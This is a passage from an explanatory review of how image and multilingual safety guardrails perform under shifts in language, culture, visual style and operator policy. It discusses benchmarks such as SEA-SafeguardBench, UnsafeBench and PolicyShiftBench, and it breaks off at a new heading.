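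Better evidence on guardrails comes from text. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, assembled prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages, each paired with an English version. Some are translations of items from English benchmarks, corrected by people. Native speakers wrote others about local topics. A third group requests content that would be harmful in a particular country, such as a blog post encouraging people to break a religious taboo. The same team tested guardrails on all three in Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*. Llama Guard 3, a text guardrail with 8 billion parameters, scored as follows:

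| Prompts | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English benchmarks | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| Written by native speakers | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Requests for locally harmful content | 55.4 | 44.1 |

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all thresholds. A model that guessed at random would score roughly the share of harmful prompts in the set. The third set contains many "sensitive" prompts that count as safe in this test, so its low scores partly reflect a smaller share of harmful prompts. Comparing the two columns within a row is therefore more reliable than comparing rows.

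Llama Guard 3 did better on the native speakers' prompts than on the translated ones, and lost fewer points between English and the local languages, so native writing alone did not make prompts harder. The requests for locally harmful content caused by far the largest loss, even though they were generated in English and then translated. A prompt's subject may therefore matter more than its original language. Llama Guard 4, a newer model that also accepts images, lost about 10 points between English and the local languages on the native speakers' prompts (94.6 against 84.7), so a newer guardrail is not necessarily a safer choice for a new region.

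### Whose judgement the labels record

A model can interpret a caption correctly and connect it with the picture but still not match the label, because people disagree about how to label the same content. Bui and colleagues studied this disagreement while keeping the content almost constant. They took 300 English memes from one website, excluded wordplay, translated the captions and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five people from each of five countries (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) then labelled every meme in their own language. All of them received the United Nations definition of hate speech.

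On average, the majority labels of any two countries agreed on 74% of memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%). US annotators labeled 51% of the memes as hate speech, while Chinese annotators did so for 63%. Only the German annotators considered a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful, probably because they remembered the mass assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute about refugees that followed.

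People within a country also disagree. When Bui and colleagues formed groups at random from all the annotators, two such groups agreed on 79% of memes on average, so much of the disagreement between countries is ordinary disagreement between people. Agreement between countries was still significantly lower, averaging 74% and falling to 67% for the United States and India.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the US and India why labels from the two countries differed. Cultural reasons, such as social norms or sensitivity about minorities, made up about 85% of their explanations, and language errors only 5%. The 85% is probably too high, because people asked to explain a difference between two countries may be inclined to mention culture. The low share of language errors is still reassuring about the quality of the translations.

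US and Indian labels differ on 33% of memes, so a model that gives each meme the same verdict in both countries cannot fully match both sets of labels, a problem that also arises with the conflicting rules on kitchen knives. If such a model matched 90% of the US labels, it could match at most 77% of the Indian ones, however well it read Hindi.

The models that Bui and colleagues tested usually agreed most with US annotators. This was true in 42 of the 50 combinations of five models, five languages and two ways of presenting the caption. On English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of US labels but 63.1% of Indian ones. Switching the memes to another language did not remove this tendency.

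Cultural bias in the training data is a plausible explanation for the closer match with US labels, but there are two others. US annotators labelled the fewest memes as hate speech, so a model that rarely flags anything would tend to match them best. They also agreed with one another slightly more than the other groups did, which makes their labels less noisy and easier to predict. An operator could test the first alternative by changing the model's flagging threshold and checking whether it still matches US labels best.

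In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) let people in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India decide which AI-generated images were harmful, instead of translating existing memes. Participants submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images. Some objected to an image of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft in parts of Nigeria. Others objected to images of people wearing sandals in an Indian temple or using the national flag as a blanket. A policy against violence, nudity and hate symbols would not cover most of these images.

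When Rastogi and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2 on the submitted images with its three default policies, it rated 55.5% as safe. This is one of the few tests of an actual image guardrail on material selected by people outside Western countries. Some of those ratings may be correct even where a participant found the image demeaning, because stereotypes, for example, violate none of the three policies. That explanation is less convincing for the images that participants labelled sexually explicit, 85% of which ShieldGemma 2 rated as safe, although the participants may have used a broader definition than Google's.

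This test used only images that someone had called harmful, so it can't measure the false positive rate. Without a matching set from the United States or Europe, it also can't show how much of the disagreement is regional. Rastogi and colleagues also found that text filters sometimes judge a mixed-language prompt differently from its English translation.

### What Nemotron 3.5's 12 languages cover

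NVIDIA presents Nemotron 3.5 as a guardrail for text and images in 12 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai. The evidence for text is fairly good. On PolyGuard, a multilingual set of prompts, Singh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.846 in English and between 0.781 (Thai) and 0.812 (Spanish) in the other 11 languages. On another benchmark, LinguaSafe, the model did as well in Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among its 12 training languages, as in English.

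Translating the English prompts in the human-labelled image data into another language, such as Korean, does not change the images. A placard in English stays in English unless someone edits the image, so the translated data does not train the model to read Korean ones. The labels also still come from the original annotators.

The paper's appendix gives results on seven multilingual benchmarks. These must contain no images, because the appendix also gives scores on all seven for Qwen3Guard, a text-only guardrail that it marks as unable to take the image tests. Nemotron 3.5's image results come from two other benchmarks, VLGuard (F1 of 0.90) and MM-SafetyBench (0.71), which are both in English.

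NVIDIA has tested Nemotron 3.5 on text in many languages and on images in English, but its published results do not cover images in other languages. The model may handle Korean memes well, since its base model, Gemma 3, learned from text in more than 140 languages and some of that ability could carry over to words in images. But an operator that has to report accuracy by language, as EU law requires of the largest platforms, could not take its figures for images from NVIDIA's results.

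Singh and colleagues note that their images come from a small number of approved sources, which may over-represent some regions and everyday settings, and they warn that the model may miss harms in less represented languages and cultures. Tasawong and colleagues list a testing limitation for SEA-Guard, a family of guardrails for Southeast Asia. It handles eight languages and accepts images, but they could test its image handling only in English because all the available image benchmarks were in English.

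### Native data, native-language prompts and local examples

Developers can extend a guardrail to more languages by translating its training data. *CREST* (2025) describes a method for text that reduces the amount of translation needed. It groups 100 languages by similarity, translates the training data into 13 well-resourced languages chosen from those groups, and relies on the model to apply what it learns to the rest. The method can teach a model to recognise a bomb threat in many languages, but it cannot add local subjects that the English data lacks. Because it uses no images, it also does not help a model read captions.

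To build SEA-Guard's training data, Tasawong and colleagues had language models generate prompts about topics such as food, festivals and politics in Southeast Asia, which gave them about 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample and found 80% of it good and another 12% awkwardly written but correctly labelled. Although local people didn't write the text, the resulting guardrails did better than most others on requests for locally harmful content.

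SEA-Guard also improved on English image tests, although its safety training used only text. On VLGuard's prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 88.4, while the regional models the team started from scored between 73 and 81. Safety training in text can evidently carry over to images, but it is still unknown whether it carries over to Thai or Burmese memes. In the team's early experiments, adding general safety data made the model worse on cultural content, so one model may not be the best choice for both general safety and cultural content.

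Fine-tuning on real local memes can also work well, but mostly for the training language and related ones. Wang and colleagues tested PromptHate, a hateful-meme detector, after training it separately on each collection. It did well on related languages, such as Italian after training on Spanish, but very poorly on distant ones. General models performed more consistently across languages.

An operator who cannot retrain a model can change the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared instructions in English with instructions in the meme's own language, and then added one example for each label, which native speakers had chosen as typical of the local culture. The table gives each model's F1, averaged over the labels and the six languages:

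| Model | English instructions | Native instructions | English with examples | Native with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |

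Wang and colleagues recommend native-language prompts, but their table only partly supports this. Native instructions alone lowered the score in four of the six models. GPT-4o mini, for example, began to react to individual rude or aggressive words in harmless memes. Adding local examples to the native instructions raised the score in all six models, and each then scored higher than with plain English instructions. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, however, English instructions with examples did as well as native instructions with examples, or better. The examples seem to have contributed more than the language of the instructions.

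Bui and colleagues also found little benefit in native-language prompts. The changes were small with GPT-4o. With Qwen2-VL, Hindi instructions raised agreement with Indian labels by 5.1 points, but agreement with German, Mexican and Chinese labels rose by about as much. The model had apparently improved at the task in general rather than moved closer to Indian views. Naming the annotators' country in the prompt did not help either, and accuracy usually fell slightly.

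Local examples are therefore the most promising of the low-effort remedies, since they can show a model what people in one place accept, but they are not reliable enough to use untested. With native instructions, a set of examples lowered Gemini's score on the German memes from 0.708 to 0.614, and with English instructions its score on the Italian ones fell from 0.676 to 0.582. An operator would need a separate set of local images, labelled by local people under its own policy, to detect such a drop.

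## Paintings, generated images and documents

The marketplace's uploads can change even if their language does not. Sellers send oil paintings, anime drawings and AI-generated pictures when the site adds a poster section, and scanned receipts and screenshots when it starts asking for proof of purchase. Each of these is a visual domain, meaning a group of images that look alike because people produce them in the same way. Moving from one domain to another is an input shift as long as the rules stay the same.

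Domains differ in at least four ways:

- Texture. Skin in a photograph has pores and soft shadows, while a cartoon has flat colours inside outlines and an oil painting has brush strokes.
- Noise. Cameras add grain, scanners add specks, and image generators leave statistical traces of their own.
- Layout. A photograph usually shows one scene. A screenshot can contain several pictures and a lot of text, and some generated images are grids of four or nine smaller ones.
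- Cues that go with a violation. Large areas of skin colour often mean nudity in a photograph but not in a drawing of a peach. *NudeNet* is prone to this kind of error even in ordinary images, since it can mistake balls or fruit for breasts, as *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns.

### Web images and generated images in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to test whether classifiers made for ordinary web images also work on generated ones. They took 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's rules for its image generator DALL·E and used a language model to help turn the definitions into 158 search terms. They then searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from web pages, and Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated images. This gave them 5,815 web images and 7,117 generated ones.

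Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or neither, and a third voted when they disagreed. Agreement was only moderate. Images labelled "neither" were too blurry to judge or contained unreadable text. Qu and colleagues discarded these, which removed 13% of the web images and 29% of the generated ones. Of the 10,146 images that remained, 40% were labelled unsafe. An operator cannot discard unclear uploads, so a real stream of generated images may be harder to moderate than this dataset.

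The study counts web images as "real-world", although web pages also contain paintings and cartoons. It therefore compares web images with generated images, not strictly photographs with art.

The test covered eight classifiers. Q16 and NudeNet are older classifiers. SD_Filter, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, blocks an image if its CLIP embedding is too close to that of any of 20 concepts, such as "nude". NSFW_Detector is a small classifier on top of CLIP that detects sexual images. MultiHeaded has five small classifiers on top of CLIP, trained on 800 generated images. The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V, are general vision-language models. Each received three differently worded prompts per image, and its majority answer counted.

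Qu and colleagues scored each classifier only on the categories it covers. Seven of the eight cover sexual content, where the F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

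SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector each lost more than 10 points on generated images, while MultiHeaded gained 12. Qu and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to training data, since classifiers trained on web images did worse on generated ones and the classifier trained on generated images did better. They also found that the generated images were noisier and more complex on average than the web images.

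The training explanation is plausible, but LLaVA doesn't fit it well. LLaVA is a general model without moderation training, yet it gained 19 points on generated images, more than MultiHeaded did. NudeNet also complicates the explanation. Qu and colleagues list it among the classifiers trained only on real-world images, but write in their appendix that its training data includes drawings and hentai (pornographic anime). Its smaller loss of 5 points might be due to those drawings or to its low score on web images.

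SD_Filter's loss may have a separate cause. Stable Diffusion produced most of the images on Lexica, and the filter blocks pictures before the user sees them. Some of the unsafe pictures on Lexica may be there because the filter missed them, in which case it would do badly on them whatever their style.

### Differences in subject as well as style

GPT-4V's overall F1 was almost the same on web images (0.712) and generated images (0.707), but its scores in individual categories changed a great deal:

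| Category | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.718 | 0.171 |
| Deception | 0.827 | 0.422 |
| Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Health | 0.405 | 0.621 |
| Shocking | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Political | 0.605 | 0.909 |

An operator who saw only the overall score would miss these changes and conclude that generated images made no difference to GPT-4V. However, the changes don't show that GPT-4V is bad at recognising spam in generated images, because the two sources differ in subject as well as style. A search of web pages for casino advertising can find real banners with readable offers, whereas the same search in a gallery of generated art is more likely to find a picture of a casino.

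F1 also depends on what share of the images in a category are violations. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.90 if half the images are violations, but 0.64 if only a tenth are. If few of the generated images under "spam" were really spam, GPT-4V's score would have dropped even if it judged images as well as before.

The other models' scores suggest that the choice of images explains much of the change. Q16, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, the four classifiers that cover all five of the following categories, did worse on generated images for hate and deception and better for health, shocking and political content. Such different models are unlikely to share the same strengths and weaknesses on generated images, so the generated sets for hate and deception were probably harder, or contained fewer violations, than the web sets. Spam is less clear,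 since InstructBLIP's score rose from 0.380 to 0.519 while GPT-4V's fell sharply.

The results for sexual content are better evidence that domain affects the scores, because some classifiers' scores rose and others' fell on the same images. If the images were only harder to classify, all the scores would tend to fall.

### Photographs redrawn as oil paintings

Qu and colleagues grouped the classifiers' errors by similarity. Many of the sexual images that SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet wrongly passed were generated nudes in an artistic style or grids of small pictures. Q16 and GPT-4V made similar errors on violence, such as passing painted fight scenes. These groups suggested that style and layout caused the errors, but the images also differed in subject.

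In the next experiment, Qu and colleagues kept the subject constant. They selected 20 realistic web images of sexual content and 20 of violence, all of which the classifiers had correctly flagged. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each image "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, from barely visible to pronounced, and also turned each image into 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids. The editing had changed the content of many of the 360 variations, so the team checked them by hand and kept 17 originals and their 153 variations.

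NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style became stronger and the grids became finer. Finer grids have this effect because an image encoder shrinks every picture to a fixed size. Many CLIP models use 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of a four-by-four grid is only 56 pixels wide.

The evidence on painting is weaker. There were only 17 originals, so a single image changes accuracy by about 6 percentage points, or more if each classifier was tested only on images in its own category. The team had chosen images that the classifiers already labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some originals may have been just above the threshold, where almost any alteration would have changed the classification.

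The experiment also did not have Stable Diffusion redraw the same pictures as photographs, so it is hard to tell whether the painted style or the redrawing itself caused the classifiers' errors. It did not test any vision-language models, so it provides little evidence about the guardrails that operators would choose today.

### Whether a painted scene breaks the rules

All of these results count a painted nude or a painted fight as a violation if a photograph of the same scene would be one. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question, but they chose to judge each image by its content and intention, regardless of its form.

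Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, made the opposite choice and treated all artistic nudes as safe. They tested three nudity classifiers on nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed. They also included pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier flagged:

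| Images | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,173 WikiArt nudes | 8.0 | 35.8 | 7.4 |
| 143 removed contemporary works | 34.7 | 47.9 | 21.5 |
| 3,043 pornographic images | 95.8 | 94.7 | 72.2 |

NudeNet let 92% of the WikiArt nudes through. This is correct under a policy that exempts art, but under one that bans all nudity it can look like a failure caused by input shift, and the classifier is nearly useless on paintings. A low flag rate on art also doesn't show that a classifier recognises art. Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks, but it also flagged the least pornography, and Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is simply more permissive about nudity.

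The results also suggest that style matters within painting. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes from before 1800 but 21% of those from 2000 onwards. All three classifiers flagged the same 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Serebriakova painted bodies more naturalistically, which may explain the difference, although the two painters' poses and settings also differ.

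Riccio and colleagues then tried to get the classifiers to accept art by fine-tuning them on WikiArt nudes labelled safe and Reddit images labelled unsafe. Accuracy rose above 95% on new images from both collections. However, all three fine-tuned classifiers accepted only about 60% of the removed contemporary works, a drop of 21 points for Private Detector.

The classifiers may have learned to treat paintings as safe and photographs as unsafe. That rule could work very well on the training data, where all the safe images came from an art collection made up largely of paintings and all the unsafe ones came from Reddit. But about two thirds of the contemporary works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, which that rule often misclassifies.

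Using CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "fine art nudity" and "porn" worked better on the contemporary works, accepting 85% of them. But it caught only 83% of the pornography, compared with 96% for NudeNet before fine-tuning.

Policies differ in how they treat artistic form. A museum policy by Song and colleagues, for example, permits nudity in oil paintings and sculptures. Xu and colleagues' rules for their VisionHarm-C test set count nude paintings as normal but treat sexual cartoons as a separate category of violation. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), the social network's "sexual-figurative" label mostly covers anime, furry art (animal characters with human features) and digitally rendered figures, while its "nudity" label covers life drawing as well as photographs.

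Under such rules, a guardrail has to distinguish a painting from a cartoon and then apply the right clause. Recognising the medium isn't enough. In an example from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), a vision-language model correctly described a white statue of a nude woman but marked it as violating a nudity policy. Either the policy had no exception for art or the model failed to apply one.

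The marketplace has to decide what its poster section allows before measuring anything, or it can't tell whether an unflagged nude painting is an error.

### Training on generated images

One remedy for a classifier that does badly on generated images is to train it on some. Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench, where about half the images are generated. On the remaining 20%, it reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V.

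They also tested PerspectiveVision and GPT-4V on five outside collections. On the 800 generated images that MultiHeaded's developers had used for training, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. On the other four collections, the two models were within 0.03 of each other. One would expect this pattern if PerspectiveVision's training had helped it with generated images.

This result is not conclusive, because no version of PerspectiveVision was trained without generated images. Qu's group also assembled the 800 images, so the model may have benefited from learning how the group labels things. Even after training on thousands of generated images, the model did much worse on a different set of them, scoring 0.675 compared with 0.844.

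Google's team tested the effect of some generated images in ShieldGemma 2's training data by removing them. The training set has about 10,000 generated images per policy, in styles ranging from pixel art to pointillism, and 120,000 images from the web. It also includes generated images chosen to be borderline, based on prompts that an earlier ShieldGemma model had misjudged. Training without these borderline images lowered F1 from 93.7 to 91.3 on dangerous content and from 85.0 to 82.3 on violence, but F1 stayed at 88.6 on sexual content.

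The gain was small, and Google measured it on images from its own generation process. The experiment tested only the effect of adding the borderline images, because the other generated images stayed in the training data.

Some of ShieldGemma 2's training carried over to other images. *ShieldGemma 2* compares the model with Gemma 3, the general model it is based on, using Google's policy on sexual content. ShieldGemma 2 had a higher F1 score on Google's generated images (88.6 against 82.5), and its lead was larger on a part of UnsafeBench that Google had relabelled under that policy (64.2 against 50.4). Both models scored much lower on UnsafeBench, but relabelling had changed many of the violations to non-violations, which tends to lower F1. Both this test and the training data mix web and generated images, so the result doesn't show which kind of training image helped.

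### Newer guardrails and generators

Scores on UnsafeBench have risen since 2024. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.84 for the guardrail GuardReasoner-VL, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4V in the original study. But not all newer guardrails are good at judging images alone. In the same tests, Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the image collections.

The rise in UnsafeBench scores may overstate progress on unfamiliar images. PerspectiveVision also reached 0.84 after training on images from the same collection, and any newer guardrail trained on them would have the same advantage. A single score for the whole benchmark does not show whether performance still differs between web and generated images.

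SafeVision-8B provides better evidence that a guardrail can handle generated images. Xu and colleagues drew the model's main training set from web images, yet the model was 91.3% accurate on VisionHarm-C, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o. More than three quarters of the images in VisionHarm-C are generated, some by newer generators than those used for UnsafeBench. Xu and colleagues chose the test images and wrote the rules, which may have favoured their own model. Only 71 of the images are labelled as sexual cartoons, too few to estimate accuracy in that category precisely.

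Older classifiers remain a poor choice for generated images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59% of them, the classifier that UnsafeBench calls MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and a service listed as Moderation API on 89.2%. MultiHeaded's early training on generated images did not make it reliable on these. The test included no photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was because the images were generated.

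There is less evidence on anime. *AniPrO* (2026) used several commercial and open models to distinguish human anime drawings from generated ones. The researchers excluded less than 5% of the images for triggering the providers' safety filters, so those filters evidently do not block anime wholesale. But the study was not about moderation, and it doesn't report whether the blocked images broke any rules or how many violating images got through.

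### Documents and screenshots

With documents, the known problem is false alarms. Singh and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 as well as Nemotron 3.5 on the presumably harmless documents and school diagrams mentioned earlier, and on a third collection of the same kind. The false positive rates were:

| Collection | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (document images) | 6.0% | 1.5% |
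| MMMU (university-level questions with figures) | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The two models have similar averages but different weaknesses. A company that processes 10,000 harmless forms a day could expect about 600 false alarms from Nemotron 3.5 and 150 from Llama Guard 4, if its forms resemble those in DocVQA. Nemotron 3.5 might be the better choice for a site that helps students with coursework.

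Singh and colleagues explain that documents can resemble privacy-sensitive content. Nemotron 3.5's default policy has a category for personal information, and a filled-in form has the names, dates and boxes of a private document even if nothing on it is sensitive. The model may have learned to treat that layout as a sign of personal information. NVIDIA had added harmless documents, charts and diagrams to the training data specifically to reduce false positives of this kind, but 99% of the images that people had labelled for safety were real photographs or text on a plain background.

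Some of the flags may even be correct under a strict privacy policy, because nobody checked each document for personal details.

Llama Guard 4's lower flagging rate on documents does not show that it classifies them more accurately, because a model that rarely flags any image will also rarely flag a harmless form. The test contained no violating documents, so it could not measure misses. Some policies do prohibit certain documents. Xu and colleagues count pictures of identity cards and of social media profiles as violations, and their test set has 100 images of each. If the marketplace wants to accept receipts but block passports, it has to test a guardrail on both.

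## When the rules change and the image does not

Rule shift occurs when the image stays the same but its correct label changes. For example, a marketplace that asks for proof of purchase may want to block passport scans, while a bank that checks its customers' identities online accepts only passports. A guardrail therefore cannot determine the correct label from the scan alone.

Rules also change over time on a single site. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes platforms that must check billions of items against hundreds of evolving policies. Fixed-category classifiers have to be retrained after each revision, and *UNIVID* (2026), a paper on video moderation, mentions systems where this means retraining thousands of separate models. A guardrail that takes its policy as text avoids this retraining only if its verdicts change when the text does.

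### One photograph under several policies

A hospital's patient library would allow the photograph from the breast self-examination leaflet, while a children's app would block it. A newspaper might print it with a health article but not with a story about a celebrity's illness. Even someone who had noticed every detail of the photograph would need to know whose rules applied, because the correct label depends on both the image and the policy.

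PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark that Song and colleagues built for PolicyShiftGuard, spells this relation out. It describes each image by yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a female nipple is visible or whether the picture is medical or educational. Each policy is a rule about those attributes. Applying its five nudity policies to the leaflet photograph and to a picture of a deep kiss gives these verdicts:

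| Policy | Leaflet photograph | Deep kiss |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Block | Allow |
| Family-safe | Block | Block |
| Medical reference | Allow | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Allow |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow |

The medical policy is more lenient than the social media policy on the leaflet photograph and stricter on the kiss. A classifier that gives each image a single score for how unsafe it is, and lets each site choose a threshold, can't satisfy both policies, because the leaflet photograph would have to score higher than the kiss for the social media site and lower for the medical one. Separate scores for nudity and kissing would help, but the classifier would also need a score for medical context, and somebody would have to write the code that combines the scores for each site.

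Even a carefully written policy can be unclear about such a picture. The social media policy's description lists medical content as allowed, but the rule that computes the label makes exceptions only for art and for cultural or sporting nudity. Someone who read only the description could reasonably allow the leaflet photograph and be marked wrong.

### Images that every policy forbids

Some images, most clearly sexualised images of children, are unacceptable everywhere, whatever an operator's policy says. Four of the five nudity policies above block them without exception. The medical policy exempts medical and educational material because the attribute it relies on also covers child nudity. Without the exemption, it would block illustrations in a paediatrics textbook.

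The objection doesn't refute the claim about relations, since a relation can give the same answer for every policy in use. But in practice, it means that if no operator may allow a certain kind of image, a separate, fixed check is safer than one that depends on text operators can edit.

Nearly every policy allows a picture of a lamp. Rule changes matter for images on which policies differ, and the share of such images depends on the site and the revision. For *Case as Judge* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues collected 50,000 public posts from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network, and had moderators label them under an original and a revised policy. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%. All the posts concerned hostility between men and women, a subject with many borderline cases, so a revision would probably affect a smaller share of ordinary uploads.

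PolicyShiftBench deliberately concentrates on images whose verdict depends on the policy. Of its 265 images, 262 appear at least once with each verdict. Its scores therefore indicate how well a model handles such images, but don't measure how often they come up.

### Five policies for the same pictures

SafeEditBench, on which QwenGuard did worse than a model without moderation training, varies both the image and the policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao and colleagues took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to remove only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two versions look almost the same, so a model can't tell them apart by the general scene.

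Google's Gemini then wrote five policies, from L1 (the most permissive) to L5 (the strictest), and people labelled every image under each policy. L3 and L4 are close to ordinary social norms, but L1 and L5 are deliberately odd. L1 classes even an image of self-harm as safe, and L5 classes a picture of a couple embracing as unsafe. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

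To see whether training on one policy carries over to the others, Piao and colleagues trained the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a single level and tested it on all five. The scores are F1, except under L1, where no image is unsafe and the score is accuracy:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
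| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50 | 20.59 | 35 | 70.97 | 65.69 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.68 | 19.18 | 40.96 | 73.02 | 84.35 |

After fine-tuning on L1, the model called everything safe. That is always right under L1, but it finds no violations under any other policy.

The result is dramatic but not very surprising, because every correct answer under L1 is "safe" and the model could fit its training data perfectly while ignoring both the image and the policy. The experiment shows how readily fine-tuning teaches a model to always give the same answer when that answer fits all the training data. It is weaker evidence about policies that forbid some images and permit others.

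Fine-tuning on L5, which has both kinds of label, did much less damage. The model gained 14 points on L5 and a few on L3 and L4, but lost 7 on L1 and 1 on L2. Piao and colleagues call the L1 and L2 losses severe, which seems too strong for these figures. Reinforcement learning on L1 avoided the collapse but improved the L1 score by less than 3 points, so the model may have stayed flexible because it learned so little.

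The table also shows why a separate score for each policy can mislead. Under L5, a model that flagged every image would have a precision of 59% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of 74, which is higher than the untrained model's 70.34. A version of Llama Guard scored 100 on L1 but 0 on L2, L3 and L5. A model that always gives the same answer can score very well under a policy that favors that answer. Testing whether a model follows the policy requires comparing its answers to the same image under policies that classify it differently.

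### Labels computed from attributes

PolicyShiftBench makes that comparison on a larger scale. It has 2,000 instances, each pairing an image with a set of seven policies, one per risk category. The categories range from nudity and violence to privacy and brand safety. On average, each image appears with 7.55 different sets drawn from 28 policies. Half of the instances should be blocked.

Song and colleagues did not ask anyone to decide 2,000 times whether an image broke its policies. They computed the labels in four steps:

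1. Three vision-language models answer factual questions about the image, such as whether it contains a legible licence plate.
2. The majority answer to each question becomes the attribute's value.
3. A program applies each policy's rule to the attributes and decides whether that policy blocks the image.
4. The instance is unsafe if at least one of its seven policies blocks the image.

The advantage is that anyone can trace a change of label to a particular clause. For example, a street photograph may be acceptable under the privacy policy for social media but not under the one for map services, because the map policy blocks clear faces and licence plates.

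A wrong attribute can produce a wrong label even when the rules are applied perfectly. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 attribute values, but this is limited evidence that the values are correct. Many of the questions are easy, since most pictures obviously contain no noose or credit card, and models with similar training can make the same mistakes. As a check, Song and colleagues had human reviewers judge instances without seeing the labels. The reviewers' answers matched 88% of the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other.

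Each half has 1,000 instances, with images that were not in PolicyShiftGuard's training data. The first half, the Adaptive Split, uses 16 policies that also appear in that training data. The second, the Shift Split, uses 12 policies that were not in it.

### The Policy Shift Score

A policy-flip pair is one image judged under two policies that require opposite answers. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers correctly under both policies. Song and colleagues compute the Policy Shift Score by grouping the instances that share an image and a risk category, finding the share of policy-flip pairs in each group that the model gets right, and averaging these shares over all groups.

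The deep kiss from the earlier table can serve as an example. Three policies allow it and two block it, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 policy-flip pairs. Suppose that a model makes one mistake:

| Policy | Correct verdict | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Allow | Allow |
| Lingerie shop | Allow | Allow |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow |
| Family-safe | Block | Block |
| Medical reference | Block | Allow |

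The family-safe policy forms a pair with each of the three allowing policies, and the model gets all three pairs right. It gets none of the three pairs with the medical policy right. Its score for the group is 3/6, or 50%, although four of its five verdicts are correct. (The benchmark scores its two halves separately, and the medical policy is in the second half, so these five verdicts would not form one group there.)

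There is a shortcut for this calculation. If A policies allow the image and the model is right on a of them, and B policies block it and the model is right on b of them, then the group's score is:

$$s = \frac{a}{A} \times \frac{b}{B}$$

Here that is 3/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. A constant answer scores 0. For example, a model that always outputs "unsafe" is wrong under every policy that allows the image, so a = 0. But on balanced data such as the benchmark's, its F1 would be about 0.67, like that of the useless model in the made-up test of 100 images.

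The general model Qwen2.5-VL-3B came close to this on the first half of the benchmark, with an accuracy of 50.0%, an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail that writes out its reasoning, averaged an F1 of 59.2 and a Policy Shift Score of 3.2 across the two halves.

Tossing a coin for each verdict would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25, because both verdicts in a pair would be right a quarter of the time. Most of the guardrails and small general models that Song and colleagues tested scored far lower because they usually gave the same answer under both policies, not because they were worse than chance at recognising risky images. Larger size helped only somewhat, with Qwen2.5-VL's score rising from 4.8 at 7 billion parameters to 27.4 at 72 billion.

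### Training on policy-flip pairs

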